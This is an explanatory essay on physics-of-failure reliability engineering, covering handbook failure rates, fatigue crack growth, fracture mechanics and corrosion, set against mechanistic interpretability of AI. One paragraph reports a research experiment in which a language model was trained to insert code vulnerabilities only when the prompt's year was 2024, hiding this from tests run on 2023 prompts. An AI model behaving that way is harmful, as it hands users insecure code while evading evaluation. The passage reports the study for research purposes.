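# Physics of failure, and whether interpretability could supply mechanistic failure models for AI

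## What it means to predict failure from its mechanism

Physics of failure is an approach in reliability engineering that predicts when a part will fail by modelling the process that destroys it, such as a lengthening crack or a wearing surface. The name comes from American military electronics of the early 1960s, though structural engineers use the same idea, often without the label. Some artificial intelligence researchers now have a similar aim. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, sometimes give wrong or harmful answers, and developers mostly find out how often by testing them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its answers, partly in the hope of foreseeing the bad ones. How close they have come depends on what a prediction from mechanism has to contain, which is easiest to see by comparing it with the older method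 of counting failures.

### Counting past failures

Counting needs no theory of why things break. An engineer divides the number of failures in a population of parts by the total hours the parts have run, and gets a failure rate, written λ. If that rate stays constant, the probability that a part survives for a time t is

p = e^(−λt)

The US military built its standard method on this formula. Electronic tubes kept failing in Second World War equipment, and in November 1956 the Radio Corporation of America, a large tube maker, published a set of formulas for component failure rates. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) traces the military's handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, to that publication. The 1965 version, MIL-HDBK-217A, gave a single rate of 0.4 failures per million hours for every integrated circuit on one piece of silicon. According to a history in the trade magazine Electronics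 Cooling, this rate applied whatever the environment or application. A circuit in a missile therefore had the same predicted chance of surviving ten years of continuous running (87,600 hours) as one in an air-conditioned office, about 96.6 per cent.

Later, less crude versions multiply a base rate by adjustment factors for quality, temperature, environment and so on, all of which the compilers obtained by regression on field data. These versions still assume a constant failure rate. That is a strong assumption, because it makes a part that has run for nine years no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. In *NASA Methodology for Physics of Failure-Based Reliability Assessments Handbook*, Lindsey (2024) accepts it where screening has removed the early defects and the part will retire before it wears out. Solder joints do not meet that condition, because they fail mainly by fatigue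 from repeated heating and cooling, yet Peter and colleagues found that one descendant of the military handbook assigns them a constant rate.

Extrapolation caused worse problems. When analysts applied the handbook's formula for a 4-kilobit memory chip to a 64-kilobit one, it predicted a mean time between failures of 13 seconds. The formula summarised the chips already in the field but not why chips fail, so analysts could not tell from it that the new chip lay outside its range.

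### Where the name comes from

The Rome Air Development Center, a US Air Force laboratory in New York State, and the IIT Research Institute held the first symposium on predicting failure from its mechanism in Chicago on 26 and 27 September 1962. Its title, *Physics of Failure in Electronics* (1962), gave the approach its name, and *Celebrating fifty years of physics of failure* (Bernstein and Nicholls, 2013) dates the concept itself to that year. The meeting became annual. In the proceedings of the fourth, *Physics of Failure in Electronics* (edited by Goldberg and Vaccaro, 1966), the laboratory's commander, Brigadier General A. T. Culbertson, gave the main argument for the approach, which was that understanding the physics offers "a valid basis for transferring experience to new device situations". He also acknowledged that the statisticians were still ahead in mathematical tools and that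 detailed models of degradation tended to become too complicated for engineers to use.

A paper in the same volume gives an idea of the work. W. M. Berger, R. S. Keen and G. L. Schnable, of the electronics firm Philco, studied the thin aluminium tracks that connect the elements of a microcircuit. In life tests some tracks broke, and in places the aluminium had vanished altogether. The three men measured the temperature along working tracks with an infrared instrument and traced operating failures to hot spots where a track narrowed and its resistance rose. Two years later James Black of Motorola published a formula for a related process, electromigration, in which the flow of electrons pushes metal atoms along the track until a gap opens. In its usual form the median lifetime is

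L = (A / Jⁿ) · e^(E/kT)

where J is the current per unit of cross-section, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. The activation energy E, which is the energy an atom needs to move, and the constants A and n come from tests on the particular metal and geometry. By the mid-1970s, Lindsey recounts, most designers had learned to size their tracks so that the median lifetime came to about ten years. That is a decision about circuits nobody has built yet, and a table of past failures gives little help with it.

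None of this entered the handbook. According to Peter and colleagues, its compilers dismissed the new models as too complex and unrealistic, and later models needed figures that manufacturers did not disclose, such as the density of defects on a chip. Contracts often required the handbook, although the cover of its last full revision, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), carries a warning against citing it as a requirement. Peter and colleagues think the whole family of methods has harmed the profession. Denson (1998), in *The history of reliability prediction*, is more favourable, crediting such predictions with five decades of successful use, provided that they form only one element of a reliability programme.

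The two camps also overlap more than their dispute suggests. Black's formula takes its form from a mechanism and its constants from tests, and Lindsey counts statistical fitting of test and field data as one branch of physics of failure. A mechanistic model differs from a handbook rate because it includes the process that leads to failure.

### The five parts of a mechanistic failure model

A brake pad loses a little material every time the driver stops. A model that uses this wear to predict when the pad will fail has five parts.

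1. The *state* is a measurable quantity that sums up how far the part has gone towards failure. Here it is the thickness of the pad. A good state makes history irrelevant: two pads of equal thickness should have the same future under the same driving, however each got there. Engineers also call such a quantity a damage parameter.
2. The *load* is whatever acts on the part from outside and changes its state. For the pad it is the energy of each stop. The load passes, and the change in the state stays.
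3. The *growth law* is an equation for how much the state changes under a given load. Suppose that each stop removes a thickness k·E, where E is the energy of the stop and k is a constant from tests on that pad material.
4. The *failure point* is the value of the state at which the part no longer does its job, say a thickness of 3 millimetres. It can depend on the load: a frayed rope that holds a light weight may snap under a heavy one.
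5. The *starting state* is the condition of the part when the prediction begins, and the model needs a way to find it. A mechanic can put a gauge on the pad. Every gauge has an error, so a careful prediction starts from the worst state that the gauge could have missed.

The prediction is then arithmetic. If h is the thickness now, f the thickness at failure and k·E the thickness each stop removes, the pad will last N = (h − f) / (k·E) stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gauge shows 10 millimetres, the pad fails at 3, and an ordinary stop from 50 kilometres an hour removes 0.0002 millimetres. The pad then has 35,000 stops left. If the driver always brakes from 100 kilometres an hour, it has only 8,750, because energy rises with the square of speed and each stop takes four times as much. If the gauge reads half a millimetre too high, the prediction is too high by 2,500 ordinary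 stops. A garage that knows only how long pads have lasted on average could not make these calculations for a driver unlike its usual customers.

Lindsey's procedure for cracks in spacecraft hardware has the same five parts: the length of the crack, the cyclic stress, an equation for growth per cycle, a critical length, and a starting flaw of the largest size that the inspection method could miss. A fixed rule sets that size as the smallest crack that inspectors detect 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence in that figure.

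Each of the five parts can be wrong on its own. For example, the state may be too simple. A common rule for metal fatigue adds up the fraction of life that each load uses, so it gives the same total whether the heavy loads come first or last. Lindsey notes that in tests the order matters. Even if all five parts are right, a model covers only one mechanism. A perfect model of wear in the pad can't predict that oil will leak onto it. Lindsey therefore asks analysts to characterise every mechanism that could cause a failure before they claim to know how reliable an item is.

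### What is inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple calculations, most of which multiply numbers and add up the results. The fixed multipliers are the *weights*, and a large language model, a network that continues text, has billions of them. *Training* sets their values. A program runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. The developers choose this procedure but not the rules that come out of it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. After training, nobody has a written list of those rules.

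When the trained network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers, called *activations*, at every layer. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations are recomputed each time. The weights resemble the material and shape of a mechanical part, and the activations resemble the stresses inside it, which exist only while the part is under load.

A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it tends to rise for several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many activations. If h is the list of activations at some layer and φ is a direction in the space of such lists, the product φᵀh measures how strongly h points along φ. If that value is high for inputs about the colour blue and low for others, φ is a candidate for a *feature* that represents blue. Barez and colleagues accept the candidate only if raising or suppressing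 it also pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Researchers dispute whether all concepts are straight directions, and Barez and colleagues report counterexamples.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. The pair lets a language model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

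*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find such features and circuits and show that they cause what the network does. The survey uses the term only for analyses that examine the network's internals and support causal claims by intervening, such as by deleting a component or replacing its activations with those from another input.

Developers usually judge a network in a way closer to the military handbook's. They run it on test inputs that it did not see in training, count the errors, and expect a similar error rate in use. Barez and colleagues object that two networks with identical test answers may compute them by different methods, one sound and the other a shortcut that breaks when the inputs change, and the test score cannot distinguish them. Looking inside the networks might, but it requires access to their activations, which outsiders often lack when a company offers only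 the finished service. Reliability engineers faced the same obstacle when chip makers withheld their defect densities.

### Wear and input-dependent failure

For a neural network, *failure* here means a wrong or harmful output on some input. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the causes of failure in AI systems as an engineer's failure analysis would, and it includes causes outside the network, such as tools that time out, software interfaces that change, and staff who trust the system too much. Failures that originate in the network itself include shortcut learning, hallucination (a fluent statement with no basis in fact), and brittleness, where a small change to the input ruins the output.

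Unlike pads, which wear down, a network with fixed weights does not age. It performs the same calculation on its millionth input as on its first. An input that produces a wrong answer today would have produced it on the day training ended, except that many language models choose randomly among likely words. The chips underneath do age, and most AI designs ignore this, as *Machines that know they are aging* (2026) points out in discussing satellites and medical implants. In 2008, electromigration in a microcontroller disabled part of the Hubble Space Telescope's data system. Ordinary physics of failure covers such faults, and remedies for them already exist.

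A network's error more closely resembles a kind of failure that Lindsey separates from wear. Radiation harms electronics in space in two ways. The dose builds up over a mission and slowly changes a transistor's properties, much as wear would. A single particle can also strike a sensitive spot and immediately flip a stored bit, even in a new chip. To predict the second kind, an engineer needs to know which particles the chip cannot withstand and how often they arrive in the planned orbit, but does not need a growth law.

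The same division works for a network. Let p(x) be the probability that users send the input x, and let f(x) be the probability that the network fails on it. The overall failure rate is then

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · f(x)

summed over all possible inputs. The first factor belongs to the world and the second to the network. A test estimates the sum without separating the two, so its result holds only while real inputs resemble the test inputs. A change in p(x), which the field calls distribution shift, can even pass for ageing. A program that screens loan applications may do worse each year with every weight untouched, because the applicants have changed.

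Some failures occur only on inputs that a test never includes. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testers who used only 2023 prompts would have found no failures, however many prompts they tried. A mechanistic model of this network would have to predict f(x) for the 2024 prompts without anyone running them.

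So the input takes the place of the load. Growth occurs only when further training changes the weights, and many developers do keep adjusting their models after release. Each adjustment can alter f(x) on inputs unrelated to its purpose. Barez and colleagues warn that earlier evaluations then describe a network that is no longer running, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour may change while the measured behaviour stays the same. An evaluation of a fixed network does not become outdated in this way, though a change in the network's users can still make it irrelevant.

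The starting state would come from examining the trained weights and activations, as the mechanic examines the pad. The mechanic can measure the pad's thickness, but there is no agreed quantity among a network's billions of weights that shows how close a given input brings it to an error.

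## Fatigue and fracture: how a crack's growth is calculated

Metal fatigue also lacked such a quantity for about a century after engineers began to study it. Fatigue is failure under repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. Railway axles in the nineteenth century broke this way, suddenly and after long service. A crack had been growing a little as the wheels turned, but many people thought the metal had crystallised in use because the broken faces looked grainy. Engineers can now calculate the crack's growth, but for a long time they predicted fatigue without considering cracks.

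### Stress-life curves and Miner's rule

The German railway engineer August Wöhler investigated fatigue systematically, and the type of curve that bears his name comes from a simple experiment. An engineer takes many similar specimens, loads each one up and down at a fixed stress until it breaks, and plots the stress against the number of cycles it lasted. Stress is force per unit of cross-section, and its usual unit, the megapascal (MPa), is one newton on each square millimetre. In 1910 O. H. Basquin proposed a power law for the curve:

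N = A / Sᵏ

Here N is the number of cycles to failure, S is the size of the stress swing, and A and k are constants from the tests. Life is very sensitive to stress because k is usually large. If k is 5, raising the stress by 20 per cent cuts the life by 60 per cent. Steels and titanium alloys often have a fatigue limit, a stress below which specimens last indefinitely. Aluminium eventually fails even under small stresses.

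Real loads vary from one cycle to the next. The rule that adds up the fraction of life each load uses, whatever the order of the loads, is Miner's rule. If a part would last N₁ cycles at one stress and N₂ at another, and has gone through n₁ of the former and n₂ of the latter, the rule puts failure at

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ = 1

with another term for every other stress level. Suppose that the part would last 1,000,000 cycles at a low stress and 100,000 at a high one. After 500,000 low cycles and 30,000 high ones the sum is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which leaves 20,000 more high cycles. Where the load follows no regular pattern, as in a car's suspension, engineers first sort the record into separate cycles by rainflow counting, a procedure that Tatsuo Endo developed.

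The sum is quick to calculate and designers still use it, although specimens often fail at sums well away from one. Its main weakness is that it doesn't correspond to any physical feature of the metal, so an inspector can't measure it on an axle and can only calculate it from a complete record of the axle's loads. N₁ and N₂ usually come from tests on smooth, carefully made specimens, so a deep scratch can greatly shorten the axle's life without changing the sum.

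Paul Paris, a doctoral student at Lehigh University funded by Boeing, studied the crack instead. Paris (1962), in *The Growth Of Cracks Due To Variations In Load*, divided fatigue into the start of a crack, its growth, and the last load cycle, in which it runs right through. He cited microscope studies in which cracks appeared in polished specimens within the first 5 per cent of their life. In tests of aircraft components, over 90 per cent of failures began at crack-like imperfections or at gouges where adjoining parts had rubbed and corroded. He argued that the cautious assumption for such components is that crack growth takes up their whole life. Crack length is then the natural state to track, but the failure point and the growth law still have to be found.

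### When a crack runs: Griffith and Irwin

Comparing the stress at a crack's tip with the strength of the material doesn't reliably predict whether a cracked object will break. In 1913 C. E. Inglis calculated the stress at the end of an elliptical hole in a plate. If the plate carries a stress σ, and the hole has half-length a and a tip of radius ρ, the stress at the tip is 2σ√(a/ρ). For a hole 2 millimetres long with a tip radius of a thousandth of a millimetre, that is 63 times σ. For a perfectly sharp crack, ρ is zero and the stress is infinite, so by this comparison any cracked object should break under the slightest load, but real cracked objects can carry loads.

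A. A. Griffith, who was studying the strength of glass, avoided the problem around 1920 by adding up energy. Take a wide plate of unit thickness under stress σ, with a crack of length 2a through its middle. The crack relaxes the material above and below it, which gives up elastic energy πσ²a²/E, where E is the material's stiffness. The crack also has two faces of length 2a, and creating them costs 4aγ, where γ is the energy of a unit of surface. The energy released rises with the square of a, and the cost only in proportion to a. Beyond some length, therefore, further growth releases more energy than it uses, and the crack runs without any increase in load. The balance tips where the two rates of change are equal, 2πσ²a/E = 4γ, which gives

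σ√a = √(2γE/π)

Everything on the right-hand side can come from measurements on unbroken glass. Griffith measured γ and E, then burst cracked glass tubes and spheres by internal pressure. The right-hand side came to 133, and the tests gave an average of 239 in the same units, so the prediction was within a factor of two without using any constant from a fracture test. Paris, in *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor*, calls this result astounding but also lucky. Glass deforms a little at the crack tip, which makes it harder to break, but water clings to the fresh surfaces and makes it easier to break, so the two errors may have partly cancelled.

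Griffith's *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids* also shows how much surface damage affects a wire. He scratched a wire in a spiral with abrasive cloth and pulled it. The scratches made the wire twist, and above a certain load up to 15 per cent of the twist was permanent.

Griffith's energy balance did not work for metals in its original form. A metal stretches permanently, or *yields*, around the crack tip before it breaks, and Egon Orowan estimated that this uses over 1,000 times as much energy as making the new surface. He and George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory were trying to explain why Liberty ships and tankers had broken during the Second World War. Both wanted to keep Griffith's balance and add the energy of yielding to the energy of making the new surface. Nobody could calculate the energy of yielding from the properties of unbroken metal, so from then on the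 model kept Griffith's form but took this value from tests in which cracked metal breaks.

Irwin then found a more convenient way to express the balance. In 1957 Irwin, in *Analysis of Stresses and Strains Near the End of a Crack*, worked out the stresses close to the tip. At a small distance r straight ahead of it, the stress that pulls the crack open is

σ(r) = K / √(2πr)

The pattern is the same for every crack that a load pulls open, whatever the shape of the part. Only the multiplier K, the *stress intensity factor*, changes from case to case. It is

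K = Yσ√(πa)

where σ is the stress far from the crack and a the crack's length (half the length, if the crack has two tips). Y is a number that depends on the geometry and equals 1 for a small crack in the middle of a wide plate. The unit is the slightly odd MPa√m. At a stress of 100 MPa, a 1-millimetre crack has a K of 5.6, and a 25-millimetre crack has a K of 28.

This formula, too, gives an infinite stress at the tip, where r is zero. Suo (2014), in *Crack-Tip Field*, describes the infinity as an artefact of treating the material as perfectly elastic and the crack as perfectly sharp. Real metal yields in a small region around the tip, the *plastic zone*. As long as this zone is much smaller than the crack and the part, the elastic pattern still holds around its edge, and K sets the size of the stresses there. Two cracks with equal K in the same metal therefore have the same stresses around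 their plastic zones, and should behave the same way inside them.

A crack runs when K reaches a critical value, the material's *fracture toughness* K_c. Setting K equal to K_c gives the length at which this happens:

a_c = (1/π) · (K_c / Yσ)²

For a steel with a toughness of 60 MPa√m and a peak stress of 200 MPa, the critical length is 29 millimetres. At half the stress it would be four times as long. Toughness is measured in tests and depends on thickness. When Paris tested aircraft skins at Boeing, one aluminium alloy was tougher in thicker sheets and another was less tough. The standard test therefore requires a specimen thicker than 2.5(K_c/σ_y)², where σ_y is the stress at which the metal yields. If the steel above yielded at 350 MPa, its specimen would need to be over 73 millimetres thick.

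### How fast a crack grows: the Paris law

In the summer of 1955 Boeing asked Paris to make sure that its new 707 airliner would not fail as the cabins of the British Comet had. Paris admits he knew nothing about fracture then. He read about 120 papers in his first weeks there, and only Irwin's seemed reasonable to him. When a Boeing colleague asked whether the energy balance could explain fatigue cracks, he thought it could not. In 1957 he saw Irwin's equations for the stresses near the crack tip, and it occurred to him that the change in K during each load cycle could determine how fast the crack grows. Three leading journals rejected the paper he and his co-workers wrote about this, and the idea became his thesis.

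The swing, ΔK, is the difference between the highest and lowest K in a cycle, so ΔK = YΔσ√(πa) for a stress range Δσ. The thesis starts from the hypothesis, which engineers now call *similitude*, that two cracks in the same material grow at the same rate if K varies in the same way over time at their tips. A 1-millimetre crack under a range of 200 MPa should therefore grow as fast as a 4-millimetre crack under 100 MPa, since they have the same ΔK. If this is true, a laboratory can measure how fast a crack grows in a small plate at each ΔK, and a designer can use the measurements to predict crack growth in an aircraft wing.

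Paris tested the hypothesis on an aluminium alloy with data from two kinds of test. In one, A. J. McEvily and W. Illg had pulled plates 2 inches and 12 inches wide from their ends, so K rose and growth sped up as the crack lengthened. In the other, a pair of forces pushed the faces of the crack apart at its centre. There K fell as the crack lengthened, because the tips moved away from the forces, and growth slowed. Both sets of data fell into the same band when growth rate was plotted against K, so K accounted for the opposite trends, which crack length alone could not explain. The frequency of loading had no visible effect on this alloy, and the average load mattered much less than the range.

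The curve also needed a formula, and several were already in circulation. One, from A. K. Head, made the growth rate proportional to the crack length to the power 1.5, while N. E. Frost and D. S. Dugdale made it proportional to the length itself. Each formula had support, because its proponents had compared it with single specimens, and each had fitted. Paris pointed out that a single test covers less than a tenfold range of growth rates, too little to tell one power from another. Paris and Erdogan, in *A Critical Analysis of Crack Propagation Laws*, repeated the point in 1963: the formulas contradicted one another, yet all of them could agree with the same small sample. Over data from many specimens and several orders of magnitude, the trend was a straight line on logarithmic scales. That is the Paris law:

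da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ

The left side is the growth in crack length per cycle. C and m depend on the material, and engineers find both by fitting the line to test data. The law is semi-empirical because Irwin's theory explains why ΔK is the right quantity to plot but doesn't give values for C or m.

Theorists have tried to derive the exponent m in Paris's law. The simplest models of how a ductile metal tears at the tip of a crack give m = 2, and *Phase-Field Models for Fatigue Crack Growth* (2019) credits J. R. Rice with one such result. Measured values usually differ. Paris's own data gave an exponent close to 4. *Incomplete self-similarity and fatigue-crack growth* (Ritchie, 2005) puts the usual range at 2 to 4 for ductile materials, with values near 10 in metals of low toughness and still higher ones in ceramics. *Subcritical crack growth* (2008) derives a power law from damage along the line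 of the crack, but m still varies with the material.

A material's composition doesn't give the constants either. The US Federal Railroad Administration needed crack growth rates to set safe inspection periods for rails, so its researchers measured them on 66 samples from tracks all over the country. The rates correlated only weakly with the steel's carbon, manganese and oxygen content and with its microstructure. *Fusion of heterogeneous data for robust degradation prognostics* (2025) describes the crack growth law as phenomenological, with constants that have to be found by experiment. *Integrated physics-informed learning and resonance process signature* (2025) uses machine learning to estimate C, m and ΔK for laser-fused alloys, where crack size is hard to measure during a test, but still calls C and m fitting constants.

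### A worked example

Norton's *Machine Design* (2018) gives C = 6.9×10⁻¹² and m = 3 for ferritic-pearlitic steels, the ordinary kind in bridges and ships. The constants come from tests by J. M. Barsom. Norton's table labels the column in millimetres per cycle, but the value of C matches the original only in metres per cycle. *Fatigue-Crack Propagation in Steels of Various Yield Strengths* presents the constants as a conservative estimate, so most real cracks in such steel should grow more slowly.

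Take a wide plate with Y = 1, a stress range of 100 MPa and a 1-millimetre crack. At the start ΔK is 5.6 MPa√m, and the crack grows by C × 5.6³, about 1.2 millionths of a millimetre in each cycle. By the time it is 25 millimetres long, ΔK is 28 and growth is 125 times as fast. To find the number of cycles in between, an engineer adds up the time that the crack spends at each length, which means integrating the Paris law from the starting length a₀ to the final length a_f. For m = 3 the result is

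N = 2 · (1/√a₀ − 1/√a_f) / (C · Y³ · Δσ³ · π^1.5)

With lengths in metres, the bracket is 31.6 − 6.3 = 25.3 and the denominator is 3.84×10⁻⁵, so N is about 1.3 million cycles.

| Starting crack | Stress range | Steel | Cycles to reach 25 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 100 MPa | ferritic-pearlitic | 1.32 million |
| 2 mm | 100 MPa | ferritic-pearlitic | 0.83 million |
| 1 mm | 120 MPa | ferritic-pearlitic | 0.76 million |
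| 1 mm | 100 MPa | martensitic | 0.41 million |

The calculated life depends much more on the crack's starting length than on its final length. An inspector who misses a 2-millimetre crack and assumes a length of 1 millimetre overestimates the life by more than half, because growth from 1 millimetre to 2 takes up 37 per cent of the life. Letting the crack reach 50 millimetres adds only about 7 per cent. An error in toughness, which mostly changes the final length, therefore affects the result less here than an error in the inspection. The 20 per cent rise in stress cuts the life by about 42 per cent, because the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.2³, or 1.73.

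The last row uses Norton's constants for martensitic steels, which are harder and stronger. A designer who switched to one of them for its strength but kept the same stress would get less than a third of the crack-growth life.

The law holds only over a limited range of growth rates, which Ritchie gives as roughly 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ metres per cycle in most ductile materials. Above that range, as K approaches the toughness, cracks grow faster than the law predicts. Below it they grow more slowly, and under a *threshold* value of ΔK they stop. *Fatigue Crack Growth Data for Various Materials* (1972) reports this slowing and stopping in thin plates of many metals, with edge cracks between 0.3 and 7.5 millimetres long. The 1-millimetre crack in the example starts at 1.2×10⁻⁹ metres per cycle, close to the bottom of the range, so a real one might last longer than calculated, which is an error on the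 safe side.

### Designing for a crack that is already there

In late 1969 a US Air Force F-111 crashed, and the Air Force had to decide whether the rest of the fleet could fly. According to Paris, engineers proof-tested each aircraft by loading it heavily on the ground. An aircraft that survived could not contain a crack above a certain size. The engineers then calculated how long a crack of that size would take to become dangerous in flight.

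Suppose that a steel part has a toughness of 60 MPa√m and survives a proof stress of 300 MPa. By the formulas above, any crack in it must be shorter than (1/π)(60/300)² metres, or 12.7 millimetres. If the peak stress in service is 200 MPa, the critical length is 29 millimetres. With the ferritic-pearlitic constants and a stress range of 100 MPa, the crack needs about 154,000 cycles to grow from one length to the other. The part is safe for that long even if nobody detects the crack. The F-111's engineers also allowed for faster crack growth in damp or corrosive environments.

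The Air Force later made such calculations a design basis for all its aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration then required them for commercial ones. This approach is called *damage tolerance*, and *Irwin's Stress Intensity Factor* (2000) describes K as its cornerstone throughout the aerospace industry. As in Lindsey's procedure for spacecraft, the designer starts from the largest flaw that inspection could have missed. The calculated growth then determines the inspection schedule, so that inspectors find the crack before it becomes critical.

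Suppose inspectors can reliably find 5-millimetre cracks in the plate from the worked example. A crack needs about 407,000 cycles to grow from 5 to 25 millimetres, so an inspection every 200,000 cycles gives inspectors two chances to find it. If the real stresses are 20 per cent higher than the designer assumed, the crack needs only 236,000 cycles and there may be only one chance. Operators of large aircraft therefore record the loads in service as well as looking for cracks.

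Other industries adapted the idea. The designer of a pressure vessel can choose a steel and a wall thickness so that a crack grows through the wall before it reaches critical length. The vessel then leaks, which people notice, instead of bursting. Under the American code for nuclear pressure vessels, designers assume a surface flaw one quarter as deep as the wall is thick, and they reduce the steel's toughness value to account for radiation.

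### Where the method breaks down

The Paris law treats the crack as a clean cut whose past doesn't matter. In the late 1960s Wolf Elber showed that this is wrong in an important way. As the tip moves forward it leaves a layer of stretched metal on both faces of the crack, and when the load falls this extra metal makes the faces meet early. The crack can close while the part is still under tension. The tip takes little damage while the crack is shut, so the quantity that drives growth is a smaller, *effective* range:

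ΔK_eff = K_max − K_open

where K_open is the value at which the tip opens. If the load falls to zero in each cycle and the tip opens at 30 per cent of the peak, the effective range is 70 per cent of the nominal one. With m = 3 the crack then grows at about a third of the speed that it would have if it never closed.

Ordinary test data include the effect of closure, so the fitted constants account for much of it when the part and the specimen are loaded similarly. The constants can be less reliable when the loading differs. In *Near-Threshold Fatigue Crack Propagation in Ultra-High Strength Steel*, Ritchie (1977) raised the load ratio (the lowest load in the cycle divided by the highest) from 0.05 to 0.70. Slow-growing cracks sped up, and the threshold for growth fell. Closure explains at least part of such a change, because a load that never falls far holds the crack faces apart.

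Overloads also disturb the prediction. A single heavy pull creates a larger plastic zone, which the surrounding elastic metal then squeezes, slowing the crack until it has grown through the zone. Paris had already noted in 1962 that changes of load level delay growth. An occasional heavy load can therefore lengthen a part's life, whereas Miner's rule counts it only as extra damage. Because of this delay, crack length and present load do not fully determine what happens next. James Newman's computer model, Fastran, accounts for this by also tracking the stretched metal the crack leaves behind. It represents the metal along the crack line as narrow strips, cuts them one by one as the crack advances, and uses the stretched strips in the wake to calculate when the crack opens. In his history, Paris still describes the threshold as disputed, partly because earlier overloads can distort its measurement.

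Very short cracks cause a larger error, which makes the predicted life too long. Cracks well under a millimetre often grow faster than long ones at the same ΔK, and keep growing below the threshold at which a long crack would stop. They have hardly any stretched wake, so they close less. They may also be no bigger than the metal's crystal grains, and their plastic zones are not small compared with their length, so K no longer describes the stresses accurately. The formula in the worked example gives 4.9 million cycles for growth from 0.1 to 25 millimetres, and 3.6 million of them, nearly three-quarters, occur before the crack is 1 millimetre long, where the formula is least reliable.

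The American testing standard suggests estimating the curve for short cracks from tests on long ones, with the effect of closure taken out. For bridge steels, some analysts do this by setting the threshold in the growth equation to a very small value. M. H. El Haddad instead adds a small fixed length a₀ to the real crack length, so that ΔK = YΔσ√(π(a + a₀)). This raises ΔK a lot for tiny cracks and hardly at all for long ones. In an online discussion, the engineer Michele Ciavarella argues that a generalised version of this correction would make the Paris law itself depend on crack size. He suspects people have overlooked the effect because most of them fit the law to a single specimen.

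Similitude is also imperfect between small and large parts. G. I. Barenblatt and L. R. Botvina had argued by dimensional analysis that C and m could depend on specimen size. Ritchie checked this against published tests on steels whose strengths varied nearly fivefold. The scatter was considerable, but m did rise with specimen width and thickness, or more precisely with σ_y√h/K_c, where h is either dimension. Ritchie's explanation is that the metal at the crack tip can yield freely in a small specimen, so the crack advances by a ductile process for which m is close to 2. In a thick specimen, the surrounding metal restricts yielding, and patches of brittle fracture add to the growth. A designer who takes m from a thin specimen may therefore underestimate how sharply growth speeds up in a thick part, especially in a strong steel with low toughness.

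All the formulas so far concern one crack. Old structures can have dozens, for example at a row of rivet holes under the same stress, and each crack raises K for its neighbours. For a long row of equal cracks with centres a distance 2b apart, K is larger than for a single crack by the factor

√[(2b/πa) · tan(πa/2b)]

When the cracks take up half of the line, the stress intensity at each crack is only 1.13 times what it would be if the crack were alone. At four-fifths the ratio is 1.57, and with m = 3 each crack grows nearly four times as fast as it would alone. Soon afterwards the cracks join into one long crack, which inspectors had no chance to see growing. Engineers call this *widespread fatigue damage*. Inspecting for a single long crack gives little protection against it, so operators have to modify or replace the affected parts, or retire the structure, before the small cracks start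 to link.

Finally, K is no longer valid when the plastic zone is large. The zone extends about K²/(2πσ_y²) ahead of the tip. At the end of the worked example, with a yield stress of 350 MPa and a load that falls to zero in each cycle, the zone extends 1 millimetre ahead of a 25-millimetre crack, which is small enough for K to apply. The part of the zone that yields back and forth in each cycle is only about a quarter as long, so K suits fatigue better than final fracture. In a tough, soft steel, however, the whole remaining section may yield before the crack runs. Paris recalls a meeting in 1964 at which the leading specialists concluded that a sound treatment of such cases was at least ten years away.

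In 1968 Rice published the *J-integral*, a sum of energy and force terms along a path around the crack tip. Its value is the same for any path, so an analyst can calculate it well away from the tip, where the stresses are easier to find. In an elastic material J equals K²/E, so Irwin's method is a special case of Rice's. Hilton and Hutchinson, in *Plastic Intensity Factors for Cracked Plates*, calculated the corresponding stresses and strains in the plastic zone for loads close to yielding. By the mid-1970s engineers were using J for fatigue crack growth as well as fracture. The derivation treats the stretching of the metal as reversible, so strictly it holds only while the load is rising. In fatigue the load falls in every cycle, so the case for using J there depends on how well it fits the tests.

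## Corrosion: why prediction still rests on fitted constants

Fatigue engineers can use K to carry constants over from a small plate to a wing, but corrosion engineers have no equivalent. They have a good theory of the reactions that corrode metal, parts of it nearly two hundred years old, and can use it to calculate, for example, whether a metal can corrode at all in a given water. They have much more trouble calculating how fast a particular pipe's wall will thin, and where.

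### The reactions and their speed

Corrosion in water is an electrical process. When iron corrodes, atoms leave the surface as charged ions, and their electrons stay behind in the metal:

Fe → Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻

Chemists call this the *anodic* reaction. A *cathodic* reaction elsewhere on the surface has to consume the electrons it releases. In acid, hydrogen ions take them up and form hydrogen gas (2H⁺ + 2e⁻ → H₂). In neutral water that contains air, oxygen takes them up (O₂ + 2H₂O + 4e⁻ → 4OH⁻). The electrons travel through the metal from the anodic sites to the cathodic ones, and ions carry the current back through the water. Metal disappears only at the anodic sites, which may cover a tiny part of the surface.

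Each reaction has an equilibrium potential, the voltage at which it runs equally fast in both directions, and chemists can calculate it from concentrations and tabulated energies. Iron's is −0.44 volts in a solution with one mole of its ions per litre, on a scale that puts hydrogen in strong acid at zero. A metal can dissolve only if its potential is lower than that of some available cathodic reaction. Iron therefore corrodes in strong acid, but gold, at about +1.5 volts, does not.

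In the 1940s the Belgian chemist Marcel Pourbaix turned such calculations into maps. A *Pourbaix diagram* has the acidity of the water on one axis and the metal's potential on the other. Each point shows whether the stable form is the metal itself, dissolved ions, or a solid oxide that may cover and protect the surface. Engineers can protect a buried steel pipeline by using an external current to lower its potential until very little iron dissolves. Wet concrete is alkaline enough for the steel bars inside it to form an oxide. But the diagram doesn't show how fast reactions happen. Titanium ought to react readily with water, yet it lasts for decades in the sea because its oxide makes the reaction extremely slow.

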